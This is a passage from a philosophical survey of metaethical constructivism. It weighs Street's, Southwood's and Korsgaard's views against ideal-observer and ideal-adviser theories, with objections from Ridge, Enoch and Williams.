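Levy thinks such gaps would be implausible even in trivial cases. A diner might judge that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the salad rather than the soup, while knowing that she can't have both. Neither judgement is deeper than the other. On Street's view they don't count as genuine judgements, so the diner seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are tasty and filling. Perhaps her judgement that she ought to have lunch gives her a reason to have anything that would do. But if we have a reason to take every sufficient means to our ends, a hungry person has a reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger too. Street could make an exception for means that the person judges she has no reason to take. Levy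 replies that this would be ad hoc, because Street doesn't let the traveller escape her reason to fly in that way.

None of this automatically brings back an idealised agent, because we can apply "drop the weakest judgement" to Ana's list without imagining a better Ana. But we still have to explain why that rule is the right one. If it is right because a sensible person would revise her judgements this way, the explanation relies on an idealised agent. If it is simply the correct way to resolve conflicts, it is a norm that nobody's values have constructed. Ana might accept the rule herself, but it would then be a fourth judgement, which could conflict with the other three, and Greif doubts that most people have any view about the order in which to consider their values.

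Street can avoid all of these answers by saying there is no fact about which of the three things Ana should do. This is consistent, and it may be right when the considerations are evenly balanced. But conflicts like Ana's are so common that, on this view, people would have far fewer reasons than they think.

### A perfectly coherent Ana

Critics can also object to Street's account of the simple cases. In the original example, Ana has to leave her job to finish the book. Coherent Ana is an imagined version of her who has the same values, knows the relevant facts and accepts everything that follows from them. Coherent Ana accepts that Ana has a reason to leave if and only if this follows from Ana's standpoint, so Street's theory gives the same verdicts as a theory about what Coherent Ana would judge. A critic could conclude that Street has only described an ideal adviser in a roundabout way.

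Matching verdicts aren't enough for this conclusion, as the example of three-sided and three-angled figures showed. We also need to know which fact explains the other. A theorem of geometry follows from the axioms if and only if a perfect mathematician would deduce it from them, but she deduces it because it follows, not the other way round. We call her perfect because she never misses what follows. Likewise, it follows from Ana's values that she has a reason to leave, and that is why Coherent Ana concludes that she does. We define Coherent Ana as someone who accepts whatever follows from those values, just as we might define a perfect circle-detector as one that detects all and only circles.

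The critic might instead describe the improved Ana in psychological terms, as Ana after a few months of calm and well-informed reflection. This description doesn't settle what she would judge, and her judgement could explain something. But it may no longer match what follows from Ana's current values. After several months with her father's letters, she might be sick of them and decide to stay in her job, even though her current values give her a reason to leave. So it is hard for the critic both to guarantee that the verdicts match and to let the improved Ana's judgement explain something.

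This defence of Street is strong when Ana's values agree, but weaker when they conflict. A coherent version of the Ana with three judgements would have dropped one of them, whereas nothing definite follows from her actual standpoint until we have a rule for choosing between them. If Street says there is no fact about what Ana should do, the two theories give different verdicts. If Street says there is such a fact, she needs a rule, and "do what a coherent Ana would do" is an obvious candidate.

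The defence also separates Street from Firth more clearly than from Railton. Railton thinks that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, which Lonnie-Plus merely takes into account. Schwartz and Velasco say the difference is that we can investigate the facts Railton appeals to empirically, but not facts about what an agent's attitudes entail. That is true of the step from Ana's values to the conclusion, but whether she ought to leave also depends on what she values and how long the book will take, which we can only find out by investigating. Street's theory differs from Railton's in the kind of link it requires. What Lonnie-Plus would want depends on how information affects someone like Lonnie, while what follows from Ana's values doesn't depend on what would happen to her if she learned more.

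That can be a disadvantage when an agent's values change by mistake. If Ana miscalculates that she could never finish the book and gradually stops caring about it, her new standpoint may give her no reason to leave. Greif complains that what is right for a person then depends on their errors. A theorist who appeals to an ideal adviser could ask what Ana would want if she hadn't made the mistake. Street can ask this only if something Ana still values makes it relevant.

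It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a change of values. Street's example is Alex, who enjoys smoking but has projects planned for his seventies and needs good health to carry them out. She thinks he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Greif imagines that Alex knows all this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking for good. Either he is going against his values or he now has different ones, and Greif sees no way to determine which from Street's theory.

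### Relativism and triviality

Even if Street's theory differs from the ideal-observer theory, it may still be a familiar one. Greif argues that it is a form of individual relativism, since people's reasons depend on their standpoints, and any reasons that everyone shares are shared by accident. On Street's theory, an ideally coherent Caligula could have most reason to torture people.

Greif also imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If he had all the facts at the time and valued nothing that counted decisively against joining, then he had no conclusive reason not to join, so his regret seems mistaken. His present values can count against joining now, but they don't determine what reasons he had then.

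Greif is right that this is a kind of relativism, although, as with Railton's adviser, the truth doesn't depend on who is speaking. Calling the theory relativist doesn't show that it is response-dependent, because the truth still depends on how Ana's values are related to one another.

Relativism raises the question of whether Street's theory applies to itself, a worry Guardo sets out in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. If constructivism is true, every judgement about practical reasons is true only relative to a standpoint. If constructivism is itself such a judgement, it too is true only relative to a standpoint. Realists could then say that it is false relative to theirs, and ignore it.

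Street replies that constructivism follows from every standpoint, including the realist's. She relies on her argument that evolution has strongly influenced what we value. Realists must either treat any match between our values and independent truths as a coincidence, or claim that evolution helped our ancestors to detect those truths. She thinks the first option leads to scepticism and the second is poor science, because we can explain our values more simply by their usefulness for survival and reproduction.

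Guardo objects that this argument uses norms about what to believe, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so these norms needn't hold for everyone. For instance, someone's standpoint might allow her to reject a well-supported conclusion if accepting it would make her severely depressed. She would be peculiar, but she would still have beliefs, and the evolutionary argument wouldn't work from her standpoint.

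Guardo's own answer to the worry is better. Constructivism isn't a judgement about practical reasons in the relevant sense, because it isn't about what any particular agent should do. It affects which of those judgements are true, but a fact can do that without being such a judgement itself. For example, the fact that Guardo likes chocolate gave Guardo a reason to eat some cookies. Similarly, an account of what makes a baseball runner safe isn't a call in any game. Constructivism could therefore be true even if some people have no reason to believe it.

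### Ridge's argument by elimination

Ridge's argument is a more general threat to Street's claim to have a new theory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, her account involves two levels of judgement. The upper level consists of beliefs about what follows from a standpoint, such as the belief that Ana has a reason to leave. The lower level consists of the attitudes that make up the standpoint, such as Ana's valuing of the memoir. Ridge argues that every explanation of what these basic attitudes are leads either to a theory we already have or to one that doesn't work.

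An agent's values might be beliefs about facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, which is the realist view. Ana's valuing of the memoir would then be a belief that it is worth writing, and whether that belief was true would not depend on her.

An agent's basic attitudes might be beliefs about what follows from her other basic attitudes. But if those are also beliefs about what follows from still others, the account is circular or empty. Hussain's series of claims about reasonable deliberators had a similar problem, since it never reached anything that could settle them.

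If the basic attitudes are more like desires or plans, they don't represent the world, and Street has to explain how one such attitude can follow from others. Expressivists have worked on this for decades because of the Frege-Geach problem. Someone can say "if leaving is wrong, then encouraging Ana to leave is wrong" without disapproving of anything, and expressivists must explain how such a sentence can be part of a valid argument. Expressivists might also suggest that Street drop the upper level and say that normative claims express the basic attitudes, which would make her an expressivist.

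Alternatively, she could keep the upper level and say that normative claims describe what follows from these desire-like attitudes. That is a form of subjectivism, and Sankaran reports that Ridge reads her this way. On his reading, a person's reasons depend on what they would want if a privileged set of their desires were more coherent. The phrase "would want" brings back an improved agent, but Ridge doesn't need it. He could say that reasons depend on what the desires entail, and the theory would still be subjectivist.

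Street says she isn't a reductionist, because she doesn't think anyone can explain in non-normative terms what it is to count in favour of something. On her view, we know what valuing is from our own experience of it, and we can describe how one value commits us to another. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this unpersuasive as an explanation of what a reason is, but the account still gives Street a partial answer to Ridge. The case of the man who needs the amputation shows that judgements about reasons have constitutive connections that ordinary desires lack, so a theory based on them isn't *simple* subjectivism. It doesn't settle Ridge's question of whether these judgements represent anything.

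Sankaran thinks Ridge goes wrong by treating normative judgements as states of mind. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, Sankaran suggests that these judgements are commitments people take on in public, and that other people help determine what those commitments involve. For example, many American Christians once accepted slavery, and abolitionists argued that slavery was inconsistent with their religion. On this view, individual believers didn't get to decide what Christianity committed them to.

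Ridge's list leaves out this option, which explains how Ana's values could commit her to something she denies. But whole communities can be wrong about what their values require. Sankaran therefore says that a person's commitments are those that others *ought* to attribute to them, and this "ought" needs explaining. Explaining it by what better-informed people would attribute would bring back response-dependence.

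### Schwartz and Velasco on "ought"

Schwartz and Velasco try to meet Ridge's challenge by working out what "ought" means. They begin with what they see as a confusion in Street's definition. When Ana deliberates, she thinks about the book and her job, not about Ana's reasons. If all goes well, she ends up with a plan, *to leave my job*, not the claim that Ana has a reason to leave. So that claim doesn't follow from within her standpoint. We could derive it from general truths about valuing and facts about what Ana values, but we would then be reasoning about Ana rather than doing the practical reasoning that constructivists care about.

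They propose that what has to follow is the plan. In its simplest form, their account of Ana's case is this:

"Ana ought to leave her job" is true if and only if, in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans, she leaves her job.

Ana plans to finish the book this year and believes that this requires leaving. In every situation where she finishes the book and her belief is true, she leaves, so she ought to leave. Having *a* reason to do something takes less, since it is enough that doing it would make anything she values more likely, even if there are much better ways to get it.

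This gives Schwartz and Velasco an answer to each part of Ridge's argument. The basic attitudes include plans, which aren't beliefs about independent values or about what follows from other attitudes, so the account is neither realist nor circular. They also deny that it is expressivist, because someone who says that Ana ought to leave is describing what Ana's attitudes entail and isn't taking a stand on whether she should go. A problem with this is that if Ana's sister tells her she ought to leave, Ana will probably take it as advice, but on this account her sister could say it sincerely while hoping that Ana stays.

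It is less clear that they avoid subjectivism. They say that facts about practical entailment aren't normative and are enough to explain what people ought to do. This is a reduction, even if the facts about entailment aren't empirical. It differs from Firth's reduction because it appeals to a relation between attitudes rather than a response. So it doesn't collapse into the ideal-observer theory, but it looks like a sophisticated version of the last option on Ridge's list.

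The definition also relies on Ana's beliefs, even when they are false. If she wrongly believes that she must sell her house to finish the book, the definition implies that she ought to sell it. Street's account avoids this by using the facts instead of the agent's beliefs, and Schwartz and Velasco could presumably do the same.

Conflicting plans are harder to deal with. If Ana plans to finish the book, keep her job and keep her evenings free, there is no possible situation in which she does all three. It is then trivially true that she hands in her notice in every such situation, and also that in every such situation she doesn't hand it in. The definition therefore implies that she ought to hand in her notice and that she ought not to.

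Schwartz and Velasco have a looser definition that could help. Under it, Ana ought to do whatever all her best-ranked options include, where the ranking might depend on how many of her strong values each option would satisfy. If we count values, her three options tie at two each. If we add up the values' strengths instead, finding childcare comes first with 9. Schwartz and Velasco require the ranking method to be independent of the values it ranks, so Ana's values can't determine whether to count or to add. They say only that some rough method is implicit in deliberation. But Ana may deliberate badly, for instance by always giving up whichever plan she thought of first. If her actual habits determine the method, they also determine what she ought to do, however careless they are. If only good deliberation counts, we need an account of what makes deliberation good.

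## Correct reasoning as the source of reasons

Southwood thinks constructivists should begin by asking what makes reasoning good. He defines constructivism as the view that standards of correct reasoning explain what reasons we have. On this view, Ana has a reason to leave her job because reasoning that meets those standards supports leaving. It is natural to suppose the reverse, that Ana has reasons for staying and for leaving whether or not she thinks about them, and that she reasons correctly if she responds properly to them.

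The standards have to be prior to the reasons they explain. If reasoning correctly just meant giving every reason its proper weight, the explanation would go in a circle. Southwood allows standards of several kinds:

- Requirements of rationality demand coherence among a person's attitudes, as the means-end rule does. Street and Gauthier rely on these.
- Rules of deliberation govern the activity of working out what to do, alone or with other people. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas bases his "discourse ethics" on such rules, and Southwood defends a similar theory of morality.
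- Substantive norms are themselves made up of reasons. Scanlon explains what we owe to each other by reasoning that responds to reasons of other kinds.

A thoroughgoing constructivist, who can't take any reason as given, has to do without substantive norms.

On this definition, Rawls explains truths about justice in terms of what reason requires of anyone who accepts that citizens are free and equal. The original position only makes that reasoning vivid, and Street reads it in much the same way. Dworkin objected that Rawls's hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it can't bind anybody. Southwood replies that Rawls doesn't ask us to honour an agreement that nobody made. This reply also weakens the argument for collapse, which assumed that constructivists explain normative truths in terms of how people would respond in a hypothetical procedure. If the procedure only illustrates the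 reasoning, the explanation of why an institution is just needn't mention anyone's response.

### What Street's definition leaves out

Street defines constructivism as the view that reasons depend on what follows from within a standpoint. Southwood considers this a real advance on definitions in terms of procedures, but he thinks it excludes theories that are plainly constructivist.

In Gauthier's theory, roughly, the correct moral principles are those that it would be instrumentally rational for each person to be disposed to follow. The theory starts from people's desires, whereas Street's standpoints consist of value judgements. It also involves many standpoints at once. Suppose Ana wants time to write, her sister wants their father's house, and both would gain if the sister took the house and paid Ana's bills for a year. Each accepts the arrangement for her own purposes. On a theory like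 Gauthier's, the reason for the arrangement is that it suits them both, and it need not follow from a standpoint they share. Southwood thinks Street could deal with these cases by letting standpoints include desires and beliefs, and appealing to sets of standpoints instead of single ones.

Rules of deliberation are harder for Street to include. The rule that you should consider the strongest objection to a plan before you adopt it, for example, requires nothing of Ana while she is asleep, although she still has the same values. Because the rule applies only when she is deliberating, we can't work out where it would lead just from what her values entail. Street's rules must also be constitutive of valuing, and neither Rawls nor Scanlon claims this about his own standards. Southwood finds any definition of constructivism that excludes Rawls and Scanlon unacceptable.

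Street could accept some of these exclusions, since her main aim is to defend a new metaethical theory and Rawls and Scanlon have more limited aims. Southwood's other complaint is harder to dismiss. On a broadly Humean theory, Ana's reasons depend on her desires, and a Humean can also describe reasons as what a person's attitudes rationally require. Street answers that valuing something is different from desiring it. Southwood thinks the role of reasoning is the more important difference. Humeans appeal to requirements of rationality to ensure that people get what they ultimately want, whereas constructivists treat the correct exercise of reason as the source of people's reasons.

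### Narrow and wide scope

Southwood also objects that Street's definition works only if the rules of rationality have a particular form. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that we can read a rule such as the means-end rule in two ways. Let F stand for Ana's judging that she has decisive reason to finish the memoir this year, M for her judging that this requires leaving her job, and L for her judging that she has a reason to leave. The two readings are:

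> Narrow scope: if F and M, then rationality requires L.
>
> Wide scope: rationality requires that (if F and M, then L).

Ana makes judgements F and M. On the narrow reading, rationality therefore requires her to judge that she has a reason to leave (L). On the wide reading, rationality forbids only making F and M without L. Ana can avoid this combination by accepting that she has a reason to leave, by deciding that the memoir isn't so important after all, or by giving up her belief that finishing it requires leaving. Even if the evidence for that belief is overwhelming, she can change her mind about the memoir's importance.

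A wide-scope rule therefore never requires a particular judgement by itself. To conclude that rationality requires L, we would also need the premise that rationality requires F and M. It isn't enough that Ana makes those judgements, and no rule of coherence requires anyone to think that a memoir is worth finishing. With only wide-scope rules, no particular judgement follows from Ana's standpoint, however strongly she feels about the book.

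So Street needs narrow-scope rules, and her definition excludes constructivists who prefer wide-scope ones, as Broome does for requirements of this sort. Southwood's definition includes them, but they would need some further standard to explain why Ana has a reason to leave, since she could satisfy the wide-scope rule equally well by giving up her intention to finish the book. Broome himself thinks that permissions, not requirements, make reasoning correct. Perhaps Ana is permitted to base an intention to leave on her intention to finish the book, but that is compatible with her also being permitted not to form the intention to leave.

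Narrow-scope rules have the opposite problem, because they seem to produce too many reasons. In Southwood's example, someone intends to kill you and believes that he can do it only by putting arsenic in your coffee. It may be irrational of him not to intend to use the arsenic, but it doesn't seem to follow that he has any reason to use it. Philosophers call it "bootstrapping" when people give themselves reasons merely by forming an attitude. Appealing to rules of deliberation doesn't obviously help, since the poisoner could reason validly from his intention and belief to a plan to use the arsenic.

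Street accepts that people can acquire reasons in this way, a reply Southwood thinks is hopeless. Kantians add a moral standard that the poisoner violates. Southwood doubts that such a standard is a requirement of rationality unless it already involves reasons, which would make a thoroughgoing theory circular. He suggests starting with "standpoint-relative" reasons, which a person has from their own point of view and which the poisoner may well have. The constructivist would then explain objective reasons in terms of these, in a way that "launders" out whatever leads to bootstrapping.

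Southwood only sketches this idea, and it could reopen the question of collapse, because he includes "preference laundering" among the procedures typical of ideal-observer theories. Until somebody explains how to launder the poisoner's reasons, we can't tell whether correct reasoning would launder them or whether the theorist would be replacing the poisoner with a better person.

### The reasoner and the reasoning

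The reaction of Firth's observer counts because of the observer's characteristics, while for Southwood's constructivist a conclusion counts because of the reasoning that led to it. Suppose every well-informed and impartial person would approve of Ana's leaving, but only because of a shared quirk of temperament. Leaving would then be right on Firth's theory, but on Southwood's definition their approval would be irrelevant unless correct reasoning also supported leaving. Ana may be tired and devoted to her father, but that doesn't disqualify her own conclusion if she reasons well.

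A critic could respond by replacing the observer with the Reasoner, an imagined being who always reasons correctly, and supposing that Ana has a reason to leave if and only if the Reasoner would conclude that she does. The two theories then give the same verdicts. But the Reasoner, like the perfect mathematician, reaches a conclusion because the standards support it, so we could remove the Reasoner from the theory without losing any of the explanation. An ideal-observer theorist who accepts this has adopted Southwood's view, so the ideal-observer theory would collapse into constructivism rather than the reverse.

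The result is different where the standards leave the answer open. With only a wide-scope rule, the Reasoner could keep the book and accept that it requires leaving, or could give up the book. If the theory counts whichever option the Reasoner would choose, it becomes an ideal-observer theory, because both options are correct and something else about the Reasoner, such as temperament, must explain the choice. Southwood's definition therefore separates the theories only as far as the standards settle the answer.

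Constructivists also disagree about how much to idealise reasoning. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* contrasts Street, who builds on the judgements real agents make, with Aaron James. For James, the correct judgement is the one an agent would reach by following the norms of practical reason in optimal conditions. This sounds closer to Firth's view, but whether it is depends on what makes the conditions optimal. If they only stop tiredness or distraction from interfering with good reasoning, the norms still explain why the judgement is correct. If they also give the reasoner traits the norms don't call for, such as omniscience, James, like Firth, would have to explain why those traits matter.

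### Standards that come from agency

All of this assumes that the standards of correct reasoning don't depend on an ideal reasoner. If correct reasoning were just whatever some idealised being would do when it reasoned, constructivism would be response-dependent again. Southwood thinks the other natural accounts of the standards turn constructivism into a naturalistic reduction, a realism about irreducible norms or a form of expressivism. Constructivists who avoid Firth's ideal-observer theory in this way therefore risk ending up with one of these views instead.

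Kantian constructivists hope to avoid this by finding the standards in agency itself. Korsgaard calls her view "procedural realism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them. "Substantive realists" think the procedures are correct because they track independent moral truths. Korsgaard objects that such truths wouldn't explain their own authority. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, we can still ask why that fact should govern what anyone does.

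Korsgaard's alternative is that some standards come from what a thing is. A house has to provide shelter, and something that can't do so isn't a house. Similarly, she thinks agents have to be effective and autonomous. To be effective, they must follow the hypothetical imperative, which is to take the means to their ends. To be autonomous, they must follow the categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. Unlike houses, agents make themselves what they are by following their standards. So Korsgaard can say that Ana should care about the standards because Ana is already trying to follow them whenever she acts.

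Korsgaard also argues from valuing in general to morality. Ana values herself as a daughter and a writer, and these "practical identities" give her obligations as long as she endorses them on reflection. She treats her ends as worth pursuing because she has chosen them. Korsgaard infers that Ana must value her own capacity for rational choice and, to be consistent, must value it in other people too. A member of the Mafia who is loyal to his family but cares nothing for outsiders is therefore incoherent and fails as a rational agent.

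Critics reply that the condition of something's value needn't itself be valuable. A medicine has value only because there is a disease for it to treat, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. Korsgaard answers that if valuing humanity is constitutive of rational activity, the argument doesn't need the general principle that the condition of something's value must be valuable. The argument then depends entirely on that constitutive claim, which a sceptic about the Mafia case would deny.

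Stephen Engstrom and Carla Bagnoli describe the result of practical reasoning as practical knowledge, a kind of knowledge that belongs to a self-conscious activity. On their view, we don't use practical reasoning to report facts that were already there. When Ana works out that she should leave, she comes to know what to do by reasoning about it, not by detecting a feature of her situation that settled the question in advance. If they are right, neither her reasoning nor an ideal observer's reaction is a way of detecting reasons, so it is a mistake to ask which detects them better.

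Kantians disagree about how much morality they can derive in this way. Engstrom accepts that we can conceive of a fully coherent Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer. He rules out Caligula's supposed reasons by appealing to general facts about moral sensibility, people's dependence on each other and their need to coordinate. This is more believable than the claim that Caligula contradicts himself, but it means the standards don't come from the idea of an agent alone. Bagnoli holds that even the authority of means-end reasoning depends on respect for others as equals. A critic could reasonably ask whether that respect is constitutive of reasoning or a moral commitment Kantians bring to it.

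If the standards are constitutive, they apply to Ana as she is and not to an improved version of her, which would clearly distinguish this view from ideal-adviser theories. But people can reason badly, and if you have to follow the standards to be an agent at all, it is hard to see how an agent could break them. Korsgaard answers that an agent has to be trying to follow them but can do so badly, just as a builder can build a poor house. Southwood isn't convinced that there are any such standards. He thinks we can easily imagine people who neither accept nor follow a valid requirement of reason and still have values and intentions.

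### Hussain and Shah's reply

Hussain and Shah object that Korsgaard's claims are normative ones that people with any metaethical view could accept. Darwall and colleagues raised the same worry about procedures and called constructivism "a family of substantive moral theories". A realist or an expressivist can agree that we ought to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone, and can add that every agent is trying to do so.

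Korsgaard might answer that a word such as "fair" proposes a way of distributing goods rather than naming a property. But we can still ask what makes one proposal correct and another mistaken. If the answer is that the correct proposal solves the problem as it ought to be solved, that answer relies on another normative claim, which realists and expressivists will explain differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection assumes a sharp boundary between metaethics and normative ethics that constructivists reject. Korsgaard thinks asking what moral words mean distracts us from the more important question of why morality has authority over us. She may be right about which question matters more, but the objection doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. It rests only on the fact that a realist can accept everything she says about how we should reason.

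Korsgaard's best reply is that a realist can't accept her explanation of why the standards are correct. She holds that we should follow the categorical imperative because doing so is part of being an agent. A realist might agree that every agent tries to follow it, but would deny that this makes it correct. Her explanation is what makes her theory more than moral advice, so Hussain and Shah's objection succeeds if she can't defend it.

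### Agents and shmagents

Enoch attacks this explanation. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate an opponent may not count as playing chess, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes a passage in which Enoch imagines a sceptic who treats agency the same way. When told that she won't count as an agent unless she follows the categorical imperative, she answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is as much like an agent as possible, but lacks the aims or standards constitutive of agency. It seems the constitutivist could persuade her only by showing that she has a reason to be an agent. But if that reason comes from outside agency, agency isn't the source of all reasons.

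Ferrero thinks the comparison with chess fails because agency is inescapable. First, every other activity falls under it, so anyone who plays chess, builds a house or decides to stop doing either is acting as an agent. Second, agency is what Ferrero calls closed under reflection. Ana can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth her time, but if she considers whether to be an agent, she is still looking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. Even a person who considers suicide is deciding, as an agent, whether to end their agency. So a shmagent who argues with us is already exercising agency, even though she says she doesn't care about it.

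Ferrero presents this as only a partial defence, since he doesn't try to derive any particular norms from agency. It also doesn't show that being unable to stop doing something gives us a reason to do it. In *Shmagency Revisited*, his chapter in Brady's collection *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), Enoch describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help being moved by the flag and the national anthem. Pointing out that he cares, or that he can't stop caring, wouldn't show that he should care.

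Enoch also denies that his argument needs a shmagent to present it. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is open to ridicule, but if her arguments are good, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem. In the same way, catching the shmagent in an inconsistency doesn't explain why the standards of agency have authority over the rest of us. Enoch seems right, because the people who want that explanation are already agents, whereas Ferrero's argument shows that nobody can demand a reason to become an agent from a position outside agency.

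In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) offers the constitutivist a better reply, that nobody needs a reason to be an agent. Some objects are red because of the way their surfaces reflect light, and this explanation doesn't require the reflecting itself to be red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why Ana has a reason to leave her job even if she has no reason to be an agent. Enoch would need to show that reasons differ from redness in this respect.

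This reply answers the demand for a further reason, but constitutivists still have to explain how agency produces reasons when chess doesn't. Paakkunainen sketches an answer that starts from the widely accepted idea that reasons are what good deliberation takes into account. The constitutivist then has to show that good deliberation is the same as deliberating well *as an agent*. The two could differ, just as someone can deliberate very well as a jewel thief without having any reason to steal jewels. Paakkunainen suggests looking for an account of agency that has independent support and matches our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. If we found one, the best explanation of the match might be that reasons come from agency.

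The suggestion is sensible, but it makes the case for constitutivism depend on an account of agency that nobody has yet established. If the account needs a requirement to respect others in order to match our judgements about poisoners and jewel thieves, we will want to know why that requirement belongs to agency. Realists can also explain any match differently, by saying that agents are built to respond to reasons that exist independently. Paakkunainen answers that an account of agency that doesn't mention reasons would make the realist explanation less plausible.

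Even if the project succeeds, it may not separate constructivism from ideal-adviser theories. Smith, who Paakkunainen thinks comes closest to the right strategy, derives Ana's reasons from what a version of her who functioned perfectly as an agent would want. That is an ideal-adviser theory with constitutive standards. Paakkunainen's own sketch is closer to Southwood's definition, because it bases Ana's reasons on what good deliberation takes into account rather than on the desires of an ideal counterpart. Both kinds of theorist can appeal to the nature of agency and still disagree about whether the reasoning or the improved agent's response explains why Ana should leave.

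## Internalist constraints and what each rules out

Firth's observer could approve of Ana's leaving her job even if the idea never appealed to Ana, however long she thought about it. Many philosophers think a reaction with so little connection to Ana can't settle what she has reason to do or what is good for her. They accept an internalist constraint, which ties a person's reasons or good to what could move her or what she could accept. If constructivism satisfies such a constraint and the ideal-observer theory doesn't, the two theories can't be the same.

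Everyday choices give the idea some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes two people deciding where to have dinner. One restaurant's huge onion rings attract them and its difficult parking puts them off, and these feelings are imperfect evidence that both facts are reasons. But philosophers use the name "internalism" for several claims about different things, four of which bear on the question of collapse. For each, we can ask whether it rules out Firth's observer, an ideal adviser such as Ana-Plus, or a reduction of normative facts to natural ones, such as facts about psychology.

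### Judgements that motivate

Judgement internalism is the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right or wrong has some motivation to act accordingly. It is one of the three claims in Smith's puzzle about motivation. Lockie (1998) sets out several arguments for it. One is that it would be odd to say that an act was wrong but that this had no bearing on whether to do it.

On Firth's analysis, to judge that leaving would be wrong is to believe that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. It seems that Ana could believe this and not care. If she could, and judgement internalism is true, her belief isn't a moral judgement and Firth is mistaken about what moral words mean. This objection doesn't affect Brandt, who uses the observer as a standard for the correctness of moral judgements, because such a standard needn't say what goes on in the mind of someone who makes one.

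The same argument threatens ideal-adviser accounts, since Ana might believe that Ana-Plus would want her to leave and still feel no inclination to go. Smith answers that she would then be irrational by her own standards, which limits the internalist claim to rational people. To use this defence, Firth would have to show that it is irrational not to care what an impartial stranger would approve of, which is much harder.

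Judgement internalism doesn't exclude reduction, since it is about judgements, not the facts that would make them true. Someone with a phobia may be unable to think that there is a spider on his arm without wanting it gone, but the spider is still a natural object. If we add that no belief can motivate by itself, judgement internalism leads towards non-cognitivism, and then there would be no moral facts to reduce. But that argument relies heavily on the added premise.

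### A deliberative route from existing motivations

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, quotes the later wording of Williams's constraint on reasons, under which someone has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has".

Williams understands both motivations and deliberation broadly. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), he counts loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as motivations, and says they needn't be selfish. Deliberating can mean finding a way to fit two aims into one week, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, or working out what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome properly may also create a desire for it or remove an existing one.

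Williams's example of someone who lacks a reason is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family is wrong if no amount of sound deliberation from what Owen cares about would lead him to join.

The argument for this starts from the role of reasons in explaining action. If family honour is a reason for Owen to join the army, then he must be able to join for that reason, which would then help explain his joining. Honour can't explain anything he does while he doesn't care about it. It could if he came to believe that it was a reason, but he would then have a new motivation. His family has to say that he would acquire this motivation by deliberating correctly. But deliberation has to start from motivations he already has, and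 none of those would lead him to join.

Sobel doubts that the point about explanation supports the constraint. If it means that there must be some possible situation in which honour moves Owen to join, almost anything will pass the test, since radical brain surgery could give a person an interest in counting blades of grass. If we require the motivation to come from sound deliberation on his actual motivations, we exclude the surgery, but the requirement then just restates internalism. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, examines newer arguments, including some that appeal to how we reason with one another, and concludes that none gives us enough reason to accept internalism either. So a constructivist who relies on Williams's constraint relies on a claim that many philosophers reject.

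Suppose, though, that it is true, and that Ana the village nurse cares nothing for her patients and couldn't come to care by deliberating. Firth's observer may disapprove of her leaving, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to stay. This rules out the observer theory as an account of reasons. Firth's theory is about what is right, however, and he can accept that Ana would be acting wrongly by leaving even though she has no reason to stay. Railton accepts that the same is possible on his own account of morality.

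Williams's constraint allows an adviser who works from Ana's own concerns. It is harder for Smith's account to meet, because his ideal agent cares about everyone's agency. Williams thought that anyone who builds moral concern into rational deliberation must argue for doing so. Unless Smith's derivation works whatever an agent's motivations, his adviser will sometimes wish for things that the actual person has no deliberative route to wanting.

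The constraint does not rule out reduction. Ana's motivations are psychological facts. If sound deliberation only means reasoning without false beliefs or mistakes about means, a naturalist can say that having a reason to act consists in there being a route of sound deliberation from one's motivations to the action.

### Being moved in so far as one is rational

Korsgaard requires that reasons be capable of moving people in so far as they are rational. This requirement sets no condition on the motivations they start with. Owen's family could accept it and add that a rational Owen would care about the family's honour. Williams would ask how deliberation could produce that concern, whereas Korsgaard's requirement leaves open what reason can do.

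Korsgaard's internalism requirement, that reasons must be able to motivate us insofar as we are rational, excludes very little until we know what rationality involves. If being rational only means being coherent and taking the means to one's ends, a rational person can ignore an ideal observer's disapproval, so the observer can't be the source of her reasons. But Korsgaard thinks that rational agents must value everyone's humanity. If she is right, an impartial observer's verdicts might closely match what moves a rational person, and the requirement gives us no grounds for rejecting the observer. Realists such as Shafer-Landau can also accept the requirement, by saying that rational people respond to reasons that are independent of their attitudes.

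An ideal-adviser account meets the internalist requirement if a rational person would be moved by whatever the adviser wishes for. A reductive account of value meets it if rationality can be explained in naturalistic terms. The requirement leaves open whether such an explanation is possible, though the word "rational" may look too normative for one.

### A good that is not alien

Railton thinks that what is good for a person must be something the person would find at least somewhat attractive or compelling if rational and aware. Any other view would be, in his words, an "intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good. Suppose an expert tells Ana that a life of competitive sailing would be best for her. If sailing would not attract her at all, however much she knew about it and however often she tried it, Railton's condition implies that the expert is wrong.

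The internalist condition seems to count against an observer theory of welfare, on which the best life for Ana is the one an impartial being would approve of for her. Nothing in Firth's list of the observer's traits guarantees that Ana would ever be drawn to that life. Railton designed his adviser to satisfy the condition, but Connie Rosati argues that people must also be able to accept how a theory idealises them. Railton's theory is a naturalistic reduction, so the condition can hardly rule out reduction.

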